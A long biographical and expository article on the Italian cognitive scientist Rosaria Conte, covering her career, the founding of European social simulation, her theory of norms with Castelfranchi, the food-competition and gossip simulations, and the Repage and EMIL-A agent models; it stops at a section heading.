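# Rosaria Conte: her career and her work on norms, reputation and social simulation

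## Career: from philosophy in Rome to a laboratory and a European field

Rosaria Conte (1952–2016) was an Italian cognitive scientist who spent most of her working life in Rome at the National Research Council (CNR), Italy's largest public research organisation. She studied why people cooperate, how they come to obey social norms, and how gossip and reputation keep them doing so. She worked out what must happen in an individual's mind for a norm or a reputation to exist, stated it precisely enough for a computer to run, and then simulated a population of such individuals to see how they affected each other. She founded the Laboratory of Agent Based Social Simulation (LABSS) for this kind of work.

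With her CNR colleague Cristiano Castelfranchi, she developed a theory of norms in which agents obey a norm for reasons, whereas many models of the time included only habit or imitation. She also did a good deal of the organising that established the meetings and learned society for social simulation in Europe. When she died, the Centre for Policy Modelling in Manchester called her "one of the founders of the field of social simulation" (CFPM, 2016). It also singled out her case for immergence, the process by which a social pattern changes the beliefs and goals of the individuals who produce it.

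### Agents and artificial societies

In this literature, an agent is a human or artificial system that acts on its own goals and beliefs. Hansson, in *Umeå researchers receive international award for best paper on software agents*, describes a software agent as a component that acts autonomously based on its goals and what it perceives around it. It may run inside a robot or be a chatbot on a phone. A multi-agent system is a set of software agents that interact, compete or cooperate in a shared environment, such as trading programs in an electronic market.

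Agent-based social simulation studies how societies work using multi-agent systems, which engineers usually build for practical tasks. The researcher programs the individuals but not the social pattern of interest, then runs the program to see whether the pattern emerges. Conte and Paolucci (2014), in *On agent-based modeling and computational social science*, describe this as explaining phenomena "by growing them".

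The standard example, which is older than the field, is a model of residential segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Anyone can run it on a chessboard with coins of two colours. Each coin represents a household, and some squares stay empty. A household is content if, say, at least a third of its neighbours on the eight surrounding squares share its colour. A household with six neighbours therefore needs at least two of its own colour. If it has only one, it moves to an empty square where it would be content, and the next household takes its turn.

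Every household on this board would accept being in a local minority. Yet the colours separate into blocks, and with a threshold of about a third, the average household typically ends up with about 70 per cent of its neighbours matching it. This happens because each move changes both the neighbourhood the household leaves and the one it joins, which can prompt other households to move. Since no rule in the model tells anyone to segregate, the run is good evidence that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but not that they did so in any actual city, which a modeller would have to show with data.

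By the 2000s the field had a fairly settled idea of how it differed from its neighbours. Squazzoni (2009), in *The challenge of social simulation*, distinguished it from standard economics by its agents, who differ from one another, reason within limits and deal mostly with those near them, and by its researchers, who do not set out to find an equilibrium. Squazzoni also wanted simulation to trace how society influences individuals, as well as how individuals influence society. Schelling's households are little help in studying society's influence on individuals, because they have one preference and no idea of what their neighbours expect of them. Conte spent much of her career arguing for agents that have some idea of what others expect of them.

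### From La Sapienza to the CNR

The fullest obituary is the *In Memoriam* page of the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS), which represents researchers on software agents. According to that page, Conte came from Foggia, in Puglia, though some accounts name Rome as her birthplace. Accounts also differ on her birth year. The European Social Simulation Association (ESSA), which she helped to found, gave 1952 in *Rosaria Conte (1952-2016)* (2016), a notice published on the day she died, while others give 14 April 1954. ESSA's date is more credible because it comes from people who had worked with her for years.

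Conte studied philosophy at La Sapienza in Rome. In 1980 a postdoctoral fellowship took her to the sociology department of the University of California, San Diego, where she worked under Aaron Cicourel, known for studying how people make sense of everyday social situations. In 1985 she completed her training with a visit to the psychology department at Johns Hopkins University. Her background in philosophy, sociology and psychology was unusual for someone who would end up working among computer scientists, but it suited the question she settled on, which was how facts about a society enter people's minds and how people's minds in turn shape the society.

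She had joined the CNR's Institute of Psychology in 1982, before the Baltimore visit, and was a junior scientist there until 2001. Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist at the same institute, became her partner in the theoretical work. In 1995 they published *Cognitive and Social Action*, a book on how social behaviour arises from the goals and beliefs of individual agents.

Her formal grade did not reflect her work by the end of that period. According to a 2001 contributor's biography in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* (JASSS), she headed the institute's Division of AI, Cognitive and Interaction Modelling and taught social psychology in the communication sciences department at the University of Siena. Her co-author on the accompanying article was Mario Paolucci, a mathematical physicist who divided his time between Italy's statistics institute and a research fellowship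 in her division. He worked with her for the rest of her life.

Accounts of Conte's career date LABSS to 1998, but that biography, published in the journal three years later, mentions a division and no laboratory. LABSS's own biography of Conte names her as its founder and head but gives no year. The parent institute was still the Institute of Psychology in 2001, but by June 2002 Conte gave her affiliation as the CNR's Institute of Cognitive Science and Technology, now the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies (ISTC). Most likely, a simulation group was working in her division from about 1998 and became known as LABSS some time later.

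As head of the laboratory, she spent much of her time running projects with outside partners. According to her LABSS biography, she coordinated eREP, a European project on reputation and governance, and SOCRATE, a national project to build a simulator of clusters of small and medium-sized firms and the reputations that circulate among them. She also took part in FuturICT, a proposal for a very large European research programme on simulating social systems, and headed a CNR project called "Society, Culture, Globalization". The biography credits her with about 160 articles and books and links to a letter of reference from Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who won a Nobel prize for her work on how communities govern shared resources.

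### Building a field

When Conte began to work on simulation, there was no European field. According to ESSA's *Conferences* page, the association's annual meetings go back to a 1992 gathering in Guildford, the first in a series called SimSoc, and to the first international conference on computer simulation and the social sciences, held in Cortona, Italy, in 1997. The subject had no society, and no journal of its own until 1998, so the books that came out of such meetings did much to unite it. Conte edited several, including *Artificial Societies* (1995), with the sociologist Nigel Gilbert, and *Simulating Social Phenomena* (1997), a collection of papers from Cortona, with the philosopher Rainer Hegselmann and the economist Pietro Terna.

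In 1998 she helped to found the Multi-Agent-Based Simulation workshop (MABS), and she edited the papers from the first one with Gilbert and the computer scientist Jaime Sichman. The workshop met alongside the main international conference on multi-agent systems, and it still meets alongside that conference's successor. The venue mattered because it brought together social scientists who needed convincing agents and the engineers who were designing them. IFAAMAS counts MABS among the longest-established workshops in its community.

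Four years later, the meetings were followed by a call to found an association, published as Moss (2002), *A European Social Simulation Association*. Conte was among the fourteen signatories, and Scott Moss, of the Centre for Policy Modelling, was acting chair. The call describes how simulation had grown from "modest beginnings in the early 1990s" to many workshops and two journals, and the signatories thought it should now grow in a more orderly way. Participants in the fifth SimSoc workshop, at Kazimierz Dolny in Poland in September 2001, had decided to start a society. A few weeks later, some participants at a US National Academies meeting in Irvine, California, independently decided the same.

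The signatories asked for regional societies under a common federation rather than a single worldwide body, for intellectual as much as practical reasons. In their view, much American work tried to build directly on conventional social theory and especially on economics, while European research had a distinctive and more varied character that they wanted to preserve. This was close to Conte's own position, since her models started from cognitive science. Their practical aims were postgraduate courses, regular conferences and fewer clashes between meeting dates. Full members would pay €50 a year.

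ESSA's website dates its founding manifesto to 1993. This looks like a slip for 2003, the year the association was founded, because the call itself is dated June 2002 and describes ESSA as still to be set up. According to ESSA, the first conference under the new name took place in Groningen, in the Netherlands, on 18–21 September 2003.

Conte was the association's fourth president, after Moss, Gilbert and Wander Jager. An IFAAMAS obituary dates her term to 2006 to 2008, but Squazzoni, who organised the association's 2008 conference, described ESSA in July 2009 as "presently chaired by Rosaria Conte", so the other reported start date, 2008, is almost certainly right. ESSA had about four hundred members by then and five special interest groups, one of them on reputation. Conte coordinated the section that included these groups. She also taught at ESSA's first summer school, held in Brescia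 in September 2010 for newcomers to the method.

### Other offices

Conte was president of the Italian Association for Cognitive Science (AISC) over much the same years that she led the European society for social simulation. AISC elected her in 2006, and IFAAMAS gives her term as 2007 to 2010, so she may have taken office the year after the vote.

Within the CNR she rose to research director and was vice president of the Scientific Council, which advises the organisation on its research. She also sat on Italy's National Bioethics Committee, which advises the government on ethical questions in science and medicine. In 2001 she became an honorary associate researcher at the Centre for Policy Modelling, then part of Manchester Metropolitan University's business school. The new European association's acting chair and acting secretary both came from that centre. Her last new appointment, in 2015,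 was as deputy head of the psychology faculty at Uninettuno, an Italian distance-learning university.

The Manchester notice describes her as always ready to debate an issue, "in an impassioned but friendly manner". The IFAAMAS obituary mentions her critical spirit and her support for affirmative action for women in science.

### Death, memorials and the Rosaria Conte award

Conte died in Rome on 5 July 2016 after a long illness. ESSA wrote of her "dramatic influence" on social simulation, both as a research field and as a community, since the late 1980s and early 1990s. The association had already arranged to hold that year's conference and summer school at her institute, and both commemorated her. The conference, on 19–23 September, was also the joint world meeting of ESSA and its American and Pacific-Asian counterparts. Paolucci chaired the summer school, scheduled for the following week.

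The Italian cognitive scientists held their own tribute in the autumn, a session at the University of Turin on 25 November during AISC's thirteenth annual conference, as announced in LABSS's *AISC 2016, Rosaria Conte Symposium*. Paolucci and Giulia Andrighetto, who had taken over LABSS as co-directors, organised it. Both later wrote a history of the field with former presidents of ESSA in *Past, Present, and Future of Agent-Based Social Simulation Modelling* (Verhagen, Moss and colleagues, 2025), presumably to represent Conte's part in it. The CNR also created a postdoctoral position in her memory. According to LABSS, the position was in "Social and Cognitive Dynamics", funded by the CNR's Institute for Informatics and Telematics, and was to be based in her old laboratory.

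Her name is most visible today on ESSA's Outstanding Contribution Award, which the Santa Fe Institute's *Joshua Epstein receives top award social simulation* describes as the association's most prestigious. It carries no money. Under ESSA's *Call for nominations* (2018), the management committee votes anonymously every other year to choose someone who has advanced social simulation anywhere in the world. Nominees need not be European, members of ESSA or still active in research. The committee says that it is not particularly interested in citation counts and that a few exceptional publications may be enough. It does ask what the person has done for the community, for example by reviewing papers, supervising doctoral students or organising workshops, and a good part of Conte's own career would fit that description.

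The first award went to Gilbert, at the Rome conference on 21 September 2016. ESSA's *Rosaria Conte Outstanding Contribution Award for Social Simulation award for Nigel Gilbert* (2017) cites his role in helping to start the field and his editorship of JASSS. Uri Wilensky received the award in 2018, chiefly for NetLogo, a programming environment for agent-based models. By then, more than a fifth of all JASSS articles mentioned NetLogo, according to ESSA's *Second Rosaria Conte Outstanding Contribution to Social Simulation Awardee* (2018). Joshua Epstein, an American pioneer of agent-based modelling, received the award in 2020, and Klaus Troitzsch in 2022. Gilbert and Troitzsch had both signed the 2002 call with Conte.

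Troitzsch is the most recent recipient listed on ESSA's *Awards* page. The association planned to present the Rosaria Conte Award two years later, in Kraków. The Social Simulation Conference's *Conference Programme* (2024) reserves an hour for it on the afternoon of 18 September but does not list a recipient.

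## How a norm enters the mind: the work with Castelfranchi

When Conte and Castelfranchi began to write about norms, designers of multi-agent systems mostly treated a norm as a limit on what an agent could do. To stop two robots from colliding in a corridor, a designer would remove the colliding move from both programs. People, however, can break a norm and usually know when they do. Conte and Castelfranchi wanted to explain how an agent that acts only on its own goals could come to follow a norm set by others, even when it would rather do something else.

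Conte and Castelfranchi gave their main account of how a norm enters the mind in *Cognitive and Social Action* and developed it in *Autonomous Norm Acceptance*, a paper they wrote with the computer scientist Frank Dignum in the late 1990s. In *The Mental Path of Norms* (2006), they returned to the account for legal philosophers and described a norm as an object with a mental side and a social side. Castelfranchi's *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing* (2013) lists the steps most plainly and restates some fifteen years of their shared work.

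*Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies* (Saam and Harrer, 1999) summarises the 1995 book's comparison of three ways to build a norm into an agent. Suppose a programmer wants an agent not to smoke in waiting rooms. One way is to delete the action. This is perfectly reliable, but the agent can't then learn new rules while running, and deletion can forbid an action but not require one. Another is to give the agent a goal of not smoking there. The agent would drop that goal whenever something more urgent came up, and the programmer would have to add another goal by hand for each new norm.

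Conte and Castelfranchi preferred to give the agent a normative belief, a belief that an action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted for a given set of agents. The agent can still break the norm, and the belief does not become a goal by itself. The agent can also pick up new beliefs, so it can learn a norm that its programmer never thought of.

### From request to compliance

The step from belief to goal rests on a more general idea, goal adoption. Castelfranchi defines it roughly as follows, for agents x and y and a goal p:

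Goal-adopt(x, y, p) = R-Goal(x, p, Bel(x, Goal(y, p)))

In words, x has the goal p because, and for as long as, x believes that y has it. x may do this out of self-interest, as when a baker adopts the customer's goal of having bread in order to get paid. For a norm, y must also want x to adopt the goal, and the goal must apply to a whole class of agents that includes x.

If a traveller lights a cigarette in a station waiting room and a guard tells her that there is no smoking, she first has to work out whether he is stating a norm or asking a personal favour, perhaps for someone with a cough. She will take it for a norm if it seems impersonal, so that the guard is not speaking for himself and would tell any passenger the same. His uniform makes the remark seem more impersonal, as would a sign. If she takes it for a norm, she then believes that passengers must not smoke in the waiting room,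 and that she is a passenger.

So far she has no reason to stop. She may find one in respect for the railway's authority, concern for the people next to her or the size of the fine. If so, she adopts the norm and forms a normative goal. She holds this goal because she holds the normative belief, and for as long as she does. (If the guard adds that the ban ended last week, she drops the goal, though she may have other reasons not to smoke.) She puts out the cigarette only if the normative goal outweighs her wish to smoke it.

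People can therefore go on smoking in the same room for quite different reasons:

- One took the guard's remark for a personal request and never formed a normative belief.
- Another knows about the ban but thinks that it covers passengers only, and he works there.
- A third accepts that the ban applies to her and sees no reason to go along with it.
- A fourth adopted the norm, but his craving was stronger, or a second norm got in the way, such as not refusing a cigarette from his host.
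- The last decided to comply and cannot find anywhere to put the cigarette out.

A higher fine might change how the third and fourth smokers behave, but it would not affect the first, who needs a clearer sign. Someone who only counted cigarettes could not tell these people apart, which is probably the best practical argument for modelling the steps separately.

Under the theory, people don't have to go through all this each time. Drivers stop at a red light out of habit, for example. But Castelfranchi points out that if an ambulance comes up behind, a driver may suddenly think about the rule and decide to break it, so the belief must still be there. The theory also explains why people who comply with a norm rebuke those who don't. The traveller has adopted a goal about passengers in general, so another passenger who smokes frustrates that goal too.

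### Threats, majorities and fines

Suppose that instead of a guard, a large man threatens to hit anyone who smokes. The traveller puts out her cigarette, but she believes only that smoking is dangerous while he is there, and she can light up again when he leaves. Or suppose she stops only because nobody else is smoking. She will start again when most of the others do. The 1995 book calls behaviour that merely matches a norm "norm-abiding" and behaviour that comes from a mental representation of the norm "norm-governed". *Normal = Normative?*, a later simulation study by Campennì, Andrighetto and colleagues, including Conte, found that agents able to recognise norms could form new normative beliefs regardless of which action was most common around them.

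Obeying a norm to avoid a fine is a harder case, and the joint work gives no single account of it. In *Autonomous Norm Acceptance*, an agent adopts a norm only if doing so serves one of its own goals, and avoiding a fine could be such a goal. Castelfranchi later held that people should ideally obey because they recognise the authority behind the norm, not to serve a further goal, and that obeying out of fear of punishment is second best. He gives the example of a pregnant woman who claims a seat on a bus as her right. If a passenger gets up out of pity, she has the seat but owes him thanks, whereas she owes him nothing if he gets up because he accepts her claim.

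The example is good and shows that motives have social consequences, but the version with Dignum answers the original question better because it starts from an agent with only its own goals. Castelfranchi has to assume a goal of respecting authority and then explain where it came from. He explains it mainly by upbringing and punishment, which can lead people to internalise a norm. In both versions, the smoker who fears a fine differs from the one who fears a punch because the first knows that there is a norm.

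### Norms as conventions

The main alternative came from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis considered two people whose telephone call is cut off. If both ring back, both find the line busy, and if both wait, nothing happens. Either can ring, as long as the other waits. Once the original caller has rung back a few times, each does best to carry on in the same way, because each expects the other to. Their arrangement is an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone, and it requires no authority or idea of duty.

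A smoking ban is different because a smoker would often gain by breaking it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri addressed such cases in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), arguing that people prefer to follow a social norm provided they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others think they should. When people have those expectations, following the norm can be an equilibrium even where selfish players would all break it.

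Conte and Castelfranchi objected in 1995 that game theory had no general account of norms as prescriptions that included conventions as one kind. They also thought it treated people as self-sufficient and so could not explain norms that benefit a group without benefiting each member. The second objection is weaker, because players in a game may follow such a norm if others punish those who don't.

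Rational-choice theorists had another response. According to Grimalda, in *A survey on the nature, reasons for compliance and emergence of social norms*, several of them added social or moral rewards to whatever the agent maximises and then applied their usual methods. Castelfranchi rejected this kind of move because it treats a duty as one more desire, whereas duties come from outside and may concern things a person never wanted. A rational-choice theorist could fairly ask why the origin matters if the weights on these rewards predict behaviour. One answer is that a weight for duty does not distinguish a smoker who ignored a ban from one who never noticed it.

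Conte, Castelfranchi and their colleagues increasingly tried to bring conventions into their own theory. Castelfranchi and Tummolini (2003) argued that people who rely on a convention predict that others will conform and also want them to, and that this already amounts to prescribing the convention. The 2006 paper proposed a single view in which norms and conventions are both kinds of impersonal command.

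Lewis's account better explains how a rule can arise without anyone issuing it and why it lasts, and it assumes much less about the mind. Conte and Castelfranchi better explain how a traveller comes to accept a ban on the day the sign goes up, before she has seen anyone obey it. Bicchieri is closer to them than Lewis is, since her theory also depends on beliefs about what people ought to do. Unlike her, Conte and Castelfranchi thought that believing in a norm involves more than believing that other people expect something, but their early simulations could not test this.

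### Agents competing for food

In their 1995 book, Conte and Castelfranchi acknowledged that they could not yet compare agents that merely match a norm with agents that reason about it: "we are far from being able to execute such a test". The same year, they published a simulation that addressed a simpler question, which was what a norm does for a population once some agents follow it. Earlier computer models had used norms to coordinate agents. Conte and Castelfranchi wanted to know whether a norm could also control aggression.

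*Introducing Emotions into the Computational Study of Social Norms* (Staller and Petta, 2001) describes the set-up. Fifty agents live on a grid of ten by ten cells whose opposite edges join, so that an agent leaving on the right comes back on the left. Each agent starts with 40 units of strength. There are 25 items of food, each worth 20 units, and whenever an agent finishes one, another appears at random elsewhere. An agent sees food in the four adjoining cells and smells it up to two steps away. Moving uses 1 unit of strength, and eating takes two turns.

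An agent that finds no free food may attack a neighbour that is eating. Both agents lose 4 units in the attack, and the attacker takes the food if it is the stronger of the two. Conte and Castelfranchi compared three strategies. "Blind" agents attack any eater, and "strategic" agents attack only eaters no stronger than themselves. "Normative" agents follow a finder-keeper norm, under which food that appears in an agent's neighbourhood belongs to that agent. They do not attack an agent that is eating its own food.

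Each strategy ran alone on the grid 100 times, for 2,000 turns each time. *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci, 1998) reprints the averages. Inequality here is the standard deviation of strength, which measures how far agents' strength typically is from the average.

| Strategy | Average strength | Inequality | Attacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4,287 | 1,443 | 9,235 |
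| Strategic | 4,727 | 1,775 | 4,634 |
| Normative | 5,585 | 604 | 3,018 |

The norm did best on every measure. Much of the gain in strength comes from fewer attacks, since each attack uses up 8 units between the two agents and produces no food. Strategic agents also fight less than blind ones, but they are the most unequal in strength, because the strong are safe from attack and keep getting stronger.

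The norm did much worse when only half the agents followed it. Hales (2002), in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, reprints the results for mixed populations, in which norm-followers ended with an average strength of 2,634 and strategic agents with 5,897. The average for the whole population works out at about 4,270, below the 4,727 that strategic agents averaged with no norm at all. So a norm that helps everyone when all agents follow it can leave the population weaker on average than no norm would if half of them ignore it.

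### Cheaters and gossip

In the 1998 paper, Paolucci joined them to see whether norm-followers could protect themselves. Strategic agents now count as cheaters. A norm-follower assumes at first that everybody respects the norm. If another agent attacks it while it is eating its own food, it permanently marks the attacker as a cheater and applies the strategic rule to it. In a second version, norm-followers that meet on the grid also share their lists of cheaters, as long as neither has the other on its list.

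| What norm-followers know | Cheaters' average strength | Norm-followers' average strength |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about others | 5,897 | 2,634 |
| Their own experience | 5,973 | 3,764 |
| Their own and their neighbours' experience | 4,968 | 4,734 |

With shared information, norm-followers did almost as well as cheaters. Castelfranchi and colleagues concluded that gossip may allow norm-followers to compete with cheaters. They report that without it, norm-followers never caught up, even on a very crowded grid, where norms otherwise helped most.

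Gossip hardly changed the population's average strength (about 4,850 with it and 4,870 without) or the total number of attacks. Norm-followers attacked more (2,031 times per run, up from 1,284) and cheaters attacked less, so gossip redistributed the burden of keeping the norm, as also stated in the paper's abstract. The result depends on the generous assumptions that no agent lies or makes a mistake about who cheated, and that none ever clears its name.

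### What later tests changed

Two later versions of the model reproduced the basic ranking of the three strategies. Saam and Harrer rewrote the model so that agents acted one after another instead of all at once, and norm-followers were again the strongest, most equal and least aggressive. Hales had agents act in random order and got the same ranking, with larger differences in aggression. He did the work during a stay at Conte's institute, where she and Paolucci answered his questions about the original.

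Conte and Castelfranchi had also suggested that norms of this kind make agents more equal. Saam and Harrer doubted this would hold in a society with inherited wealth. In their version, two neighbours occasionally pool their strength, leave it to two children and die. Norm-followers were still the most equal group when the children inherited equal shares, but when one child got 90 per cent, inequality rose to 11,392 among norm-followers, compared with 9,304 among strategic agents and 7,662 among blind ones.

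Saam and Harrer concluded that the norm increases inequality in most unequal societies, an argument they trace back to Marx. Their figures support only the weaker conclusion that unequal inheritance removed the norm's equalising effect, without reversing it in relative terms. The standard deviation of strength was higher among norm-followers than among blind agents, but so was the average (7,404 against 4,852), and a standard deviation tends to grow with the average. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives between 1.5 and 1.6 for all three strategies. In the original runs, this ratio was about 0.11 for norm-followers and over 0.3 for the others.

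Much the same is true of their second experiment, in which food that landed on an agent was worth more if the agent was already strong. The food's value was 20 + β(s − 40), where s is the agent's strength on the previous turn and β sets how far the strong are favoured. With β at 0.2, norm-followers were clearly the most equal. With β at 10, their standard deviation was slightly higher than that of blind agents (7,879 against 7,651), but their average strength was more than a third higher. The original claim about equality needs at least a qualification, because it depended on a world where all agents had the same chance of finding food and none left anything to their children.

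The result on gossip was less robust than the basic ranking. In Hales's replication, sharing information raised norm-followers from 2,870 to 3,880, still below the cheaters' 4,317. He then let agents judge whole groups, so that one attack gave every member of the attacker's group a bad name. When one group contained all the cheaters and the other all the norm-followers, the norm-followers came out ahead, 4,559 to 3,730, because they no longer had to be attacked by each cheater to identify it. But when Hales swapped a single agent between the two groups, their lead disappeared, because each group soon had a bad name and almost every agent ended up behaving strategically.

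None of these experiments shows whether a norm would survive if agents could change strategy. Paolucci and Conte (1999) addressed part of this question in *Reproduction of normative agents* by comparing how well the strategies reproduced. When Saam and Harrer let agents learn from one another, one group nearly always died out.

Saam and Harrer's most serious criticism concerns the link between the simulation and the theory. The agents in the food model have no normative beliefs. Those that follow the norm do so because they are programmed to, which is the first and crudest of the three designs in the 1995 book. Saam and Harrer also argue that the cheaters can't really violate the norm, because nobody imposed it on them. Staller and Petta defend the simplicity as deliberate, since the study was about what a norm does for a population. This is reasonable, but it means that the results are evidence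 about a rule of property and have very little bearing on how a norm enters anyone's mind.

Staller and Petta's own agents came a little closer. Each had a level of hunger, equal to the difference between the strength it needed and the strength it had, and a fixed concern for keeping the norm. Before robbing an owner, it subtracted the concern from the hunger and held back if the result was negative. The same agent could therefore respect the norm when slightly hungry and steal when starving. Staller and Petta reproduced the 1995 results and also got consistent ones with this conditional obedience. In *Homo Socionicus*, a survey of simulation models of norms, Neumann (2008) still found their treatment of what happens inside the agent too coarse to explain how norms regulate behaviour.

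## What LABSS modelled: reputation, the spread of norms and punishment

In the 1998 version of the food model, a norm-follower immediately believed whatever a neighbour told it about cheaters. People are warier of gossip. They may doubt a story but still repeat it, or keep dealing with someone everyone else criticises. Conte and Paolucci wanted a theory that allowed for this, and published one in *Reputation in Artificial Societies* (2002).

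### Image and reputation

The theory separates two things that earlier models had mostly treated as one. An image is an agent's own evaluation of another agent. Reputation is what people say about an agent, which others can pass on without believing it themselves. Sabater, Paolucci and Conte (2006), in *Repage*, describe several steps between the two. Suppose Ana is thinking of hiring a local plumber:

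- If he once flooded her kitchen and she thinks him careless, that is her image of him.
- If she believes that Bruno and Carla both think him careless, she holds a shared evaluation. She will probably come to agree if she trusts them.
- If she believes that Bruno and Carla would both tell her there is talk of his being careless, she holds a shared voice. She need not know what either of them thinks.
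- If she believes that people in town say he is careless, but could not list who, she knows his reputation.

Ana can believe that the plumber has a terrible reputation and also think him excellent, without contradicting herself.

The distinction explains why gossip carries so little risk for the speaker. If Bruno tells Ana that the plumber is careless and the plumber then does a good job, she will trust Bruno less. If Bruno says only that people call the plumber careless, he has claimed only that the rumour exists, which may be true. A reputation can therefore spread through a population even when most people think it is undeserved.

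Sabater and colleagues argue that agents must be free to pass on evaluations without believing them, because evaluations would otherwise soon stop circulating. But this freedom also helps liars, who do best to present a lie as something they heard. In *Reputation for Complex Societies*, Giardini, Conte and Paolucci later described reputation as a distributed instrument of social order, meaning that a group can use it without a central authority.

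Conte and Paolucci also considered online markets. They suggested that eBay's overwhelmingly positive ratings reflected a "courtesy equilibrium", in which users rate each other kindly and the ratings no longer deter fraud. Their theory offers a likely reason. A signed rating publicly states the rater's own image of someone, so the rater has to answer for it, unlike a person passing on gossip.

### How Repage stores and combines them

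Repage is a program that gives an artificial agent both kinds of evaluation. Its first author, Jordi Sabater-Mir, had earlier developed the reputation system ReGreT for his doctorate in Barcelona. An evaluation in Repage consists of five weights that add up to one, spread over a scale from very bad to very good, plus a number for how strongly the agent holds it. This is more complicated than a single score, but closer to the imprecise way people describe each other.

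When another agent offers an opinion, Repage keeps the content but reduces the opinion's strength according to the listener's image of the speaker as an informant. That image is divided among five levels, scored from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), and the program divides their weighted sum by five. An informant rated one-fifth bad, one-fifth neutral and three-fifths good gets (0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) / 5 = 0.48, so the opinion keeps just under half its strength. Repage gives the agent's own dealings more weight if more money was at stake.

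To combine several evaluations, Repage multiplies the weights at each level and rescales the results to add up to one. Ignoring strength, two reports of (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) give roughly (0.04, 0.04, 0.17, 0.375, 0.375). The weight on "good" or "very good" rises from 60 per cent in each report to 75 per cent in the combined result. An undecided report, with 0.2 at every level, changes nothing, whereas averaging it with a firm opinion would weaken that opinion. Multiplication handles gossip poorly, though, because if both informants are repeating the same third person, the listener becomes more certain without having learned anything new.

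The program stores images and reputations separately in a linked memory. It builds images from the agent's own transactions and from opinions that others state as their own, and reputations from others' reports of what people say. Each starts as a "candidate" and becomes a full image or reputation once it has enough support. If two important beliefs about the same agent conflict, a component called the analyzer generates suggestions for resolving the conflict, such as asking someone else or making a small purchase. The agent's planning module decides whether to act on them.

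Sabater and colleagues demonstrated all this with a buyer who knows nothing about a seller. In one run, an informant tells the buyer that the seller is very good. The buyer does not know the informant, so the tip has little effect. Six other agents then report on the informant, three favourably and three unfavourably, so the buyer remains largely unsure. The buyer risks a cheap purchase, and it goes well. This gives the buyer a positive image of the seller and confirms the informant's tip. The informant's standing therefore rises, which in turn strengthens the image of the seller. The one purchase has then counted twice by the time a threshold in Repage stops the loop.

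In the other run, the buyer has already had a couple of good transactions with the seller when four informants report that the seller has a bad reputation. Repage stores the good image and the bad reputation separately. ReGreT would have combined others' opinions and the rumours they passed on into one value, so the buyer could no longer distinguish them.

In the second run, an informant who gives a false opinion loses standing when the buyer's own experience contradicts it, but one who passes on a false rumour keeps their standing, because Repage does not count reports of reputation for or against the person who makes them. This is faithful to the theory. The buyer's main protection against a false rumour is therefore to deal with the seller directly, and a buyer who has never done so has little basis for judging the rumour.

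Both runs follow one agent's memory, so they don't show whether a whole market would do better with reputation than with image alone. Sabater and colleagues left that comparison for later work. In *Reputation for innovating social networks*, Conte, Paolucci and Sabater-Mir drew on later simulations with Repage to argue that reputation supports larger and more changeable networks than familiarity does, because people who rely on familiarity shut out anyone they do not already trust.

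It is unclear how closely Repage matches real gossip. Its designers took some general tendencies from psychology, such as the greater weight people give to bad news, but mostly chose the simplest rule available for setting the strength of a belief. Fitting these rules to real behaviour would require a record of what each person heard, believed and repeated.

### How agents recognise a norm

The agents in the food model followed their norm because a programmer had written it into their code. The laboratory's next big project, EMIL, aimed to build agents that could detect a norm on their own. *Emergence In the Loop*, by Andrighetto, Conte and Turrini, describes EMIL as a three-year project funded by the European Commission.

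Its central idea was immergence, the process by which a social pattern gets into people's minds. Suppose a few people at a bus stop happen to stand in a line. Others join the end, and someone tells a newcomer that there is a queue. The newcomer then believes that people must queue here, keeps to the line for that reason and glares at the next person who doesn't. In *The Immergence of Norms in Agent Worlds*, Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì made the strong claim that norms emerge in a society only to the extent that they immerge in its members' minds.

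EMIL-A, the project's agent architecture, has separate modules for recognising, adopting and complying with a norm, the steps that Conte and Castelfranchi had described. Another mechanism tracks each norm's salience, or how active the norm seems to be in the group. The recognition module was the new part, and Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte explain how it works in *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (2013).

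An agent might be a new employee in an office with a shared kitchen, where a colleague says "You must wash your own cup", or that it is rude not to. Either remark gives the agent a candidate belief that one must wash one's cup, and makes it more alert to anything else on the subject. Seeing colleagues wash their cups then counts as support, as does hearing that Paul always washes his or getting a polite request to do the same. Once the share of people who comply passes a threshold, the candidate becomes a normative belief and enters long-term memory, where the agent ranks its norms by salience. If no more evidence turns up within a set time, the agent forgets the candidate.

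An EMIL-A agent thus needs both a prescription and evidence that people follow it. In the earlier theory, by contrast, a traveller could accept a smoking ban on the day the sign went up. The change brings Conte closer to Bicchieri, who holds that a norm works partly because of what people expect others to do. The requirement makes sense for social norms, which nobody enacts, but an EMIL-A agent would have trouble recognising a norm that most people break, such as a speed limit on an empty road.

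### Imitators and norm-recognisers

The laboratory tested the architecture against the obvious alternative, an agent that copies what most others do. *The Complex Loop of Norm Emergence* (2010), by Andrighetto, Campennì, Cecconi and Conte, compared a population of these imitators with a population of norm-recognisers as the agents moved between social settings. The norm-recognisers settled permanently on a single action, but the imitators never did. This is probably because an imitator starts copying the agents around it when it enters a new setting, while a norm-recogniser keeps the beliefs it already has.

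In *Normal = Normative?*, Campennì and colleagues added a barrier that suddenly stopped agents from moving between settings. Norm-recognisers then formed new norms more easily, whichever action was most common, presumably because agents on each side heard and saw only one another. Imitation alone could hardly produce this result, since an imitator has no way to prefer a less common action.

These simulations give good evidence that a population of agents who recognise norms can end up behaving differently from one whose agents copy behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the details of EMIL-A are right. In the 2010 version, a norm's salience could rise but never fall, which makes stable agreement among the agents less surprising. It also meant that some norms came to interfere too much with agents' decisions, and the team was working on a way to let unused norms fade.

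The later stages of the architecture also received less testing than the first. Even in 2013, Cecconi and colleagues used a simplified version in which the recognition module alone drove decisions, so their agents did not decide whether to adopt a norm they had recognised, a choice central to the original theory. The agents lived on an abstract grid and coloured its cells. The paper opens with a six-year study at the University of Virginia, in which correcting students' mistaken ideas about campus drinking was followed by far fewer alcohol-related problems. Such data would be a good test of the threshold, because the researchers changed what students believed about their peers.

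### Internalising a norm
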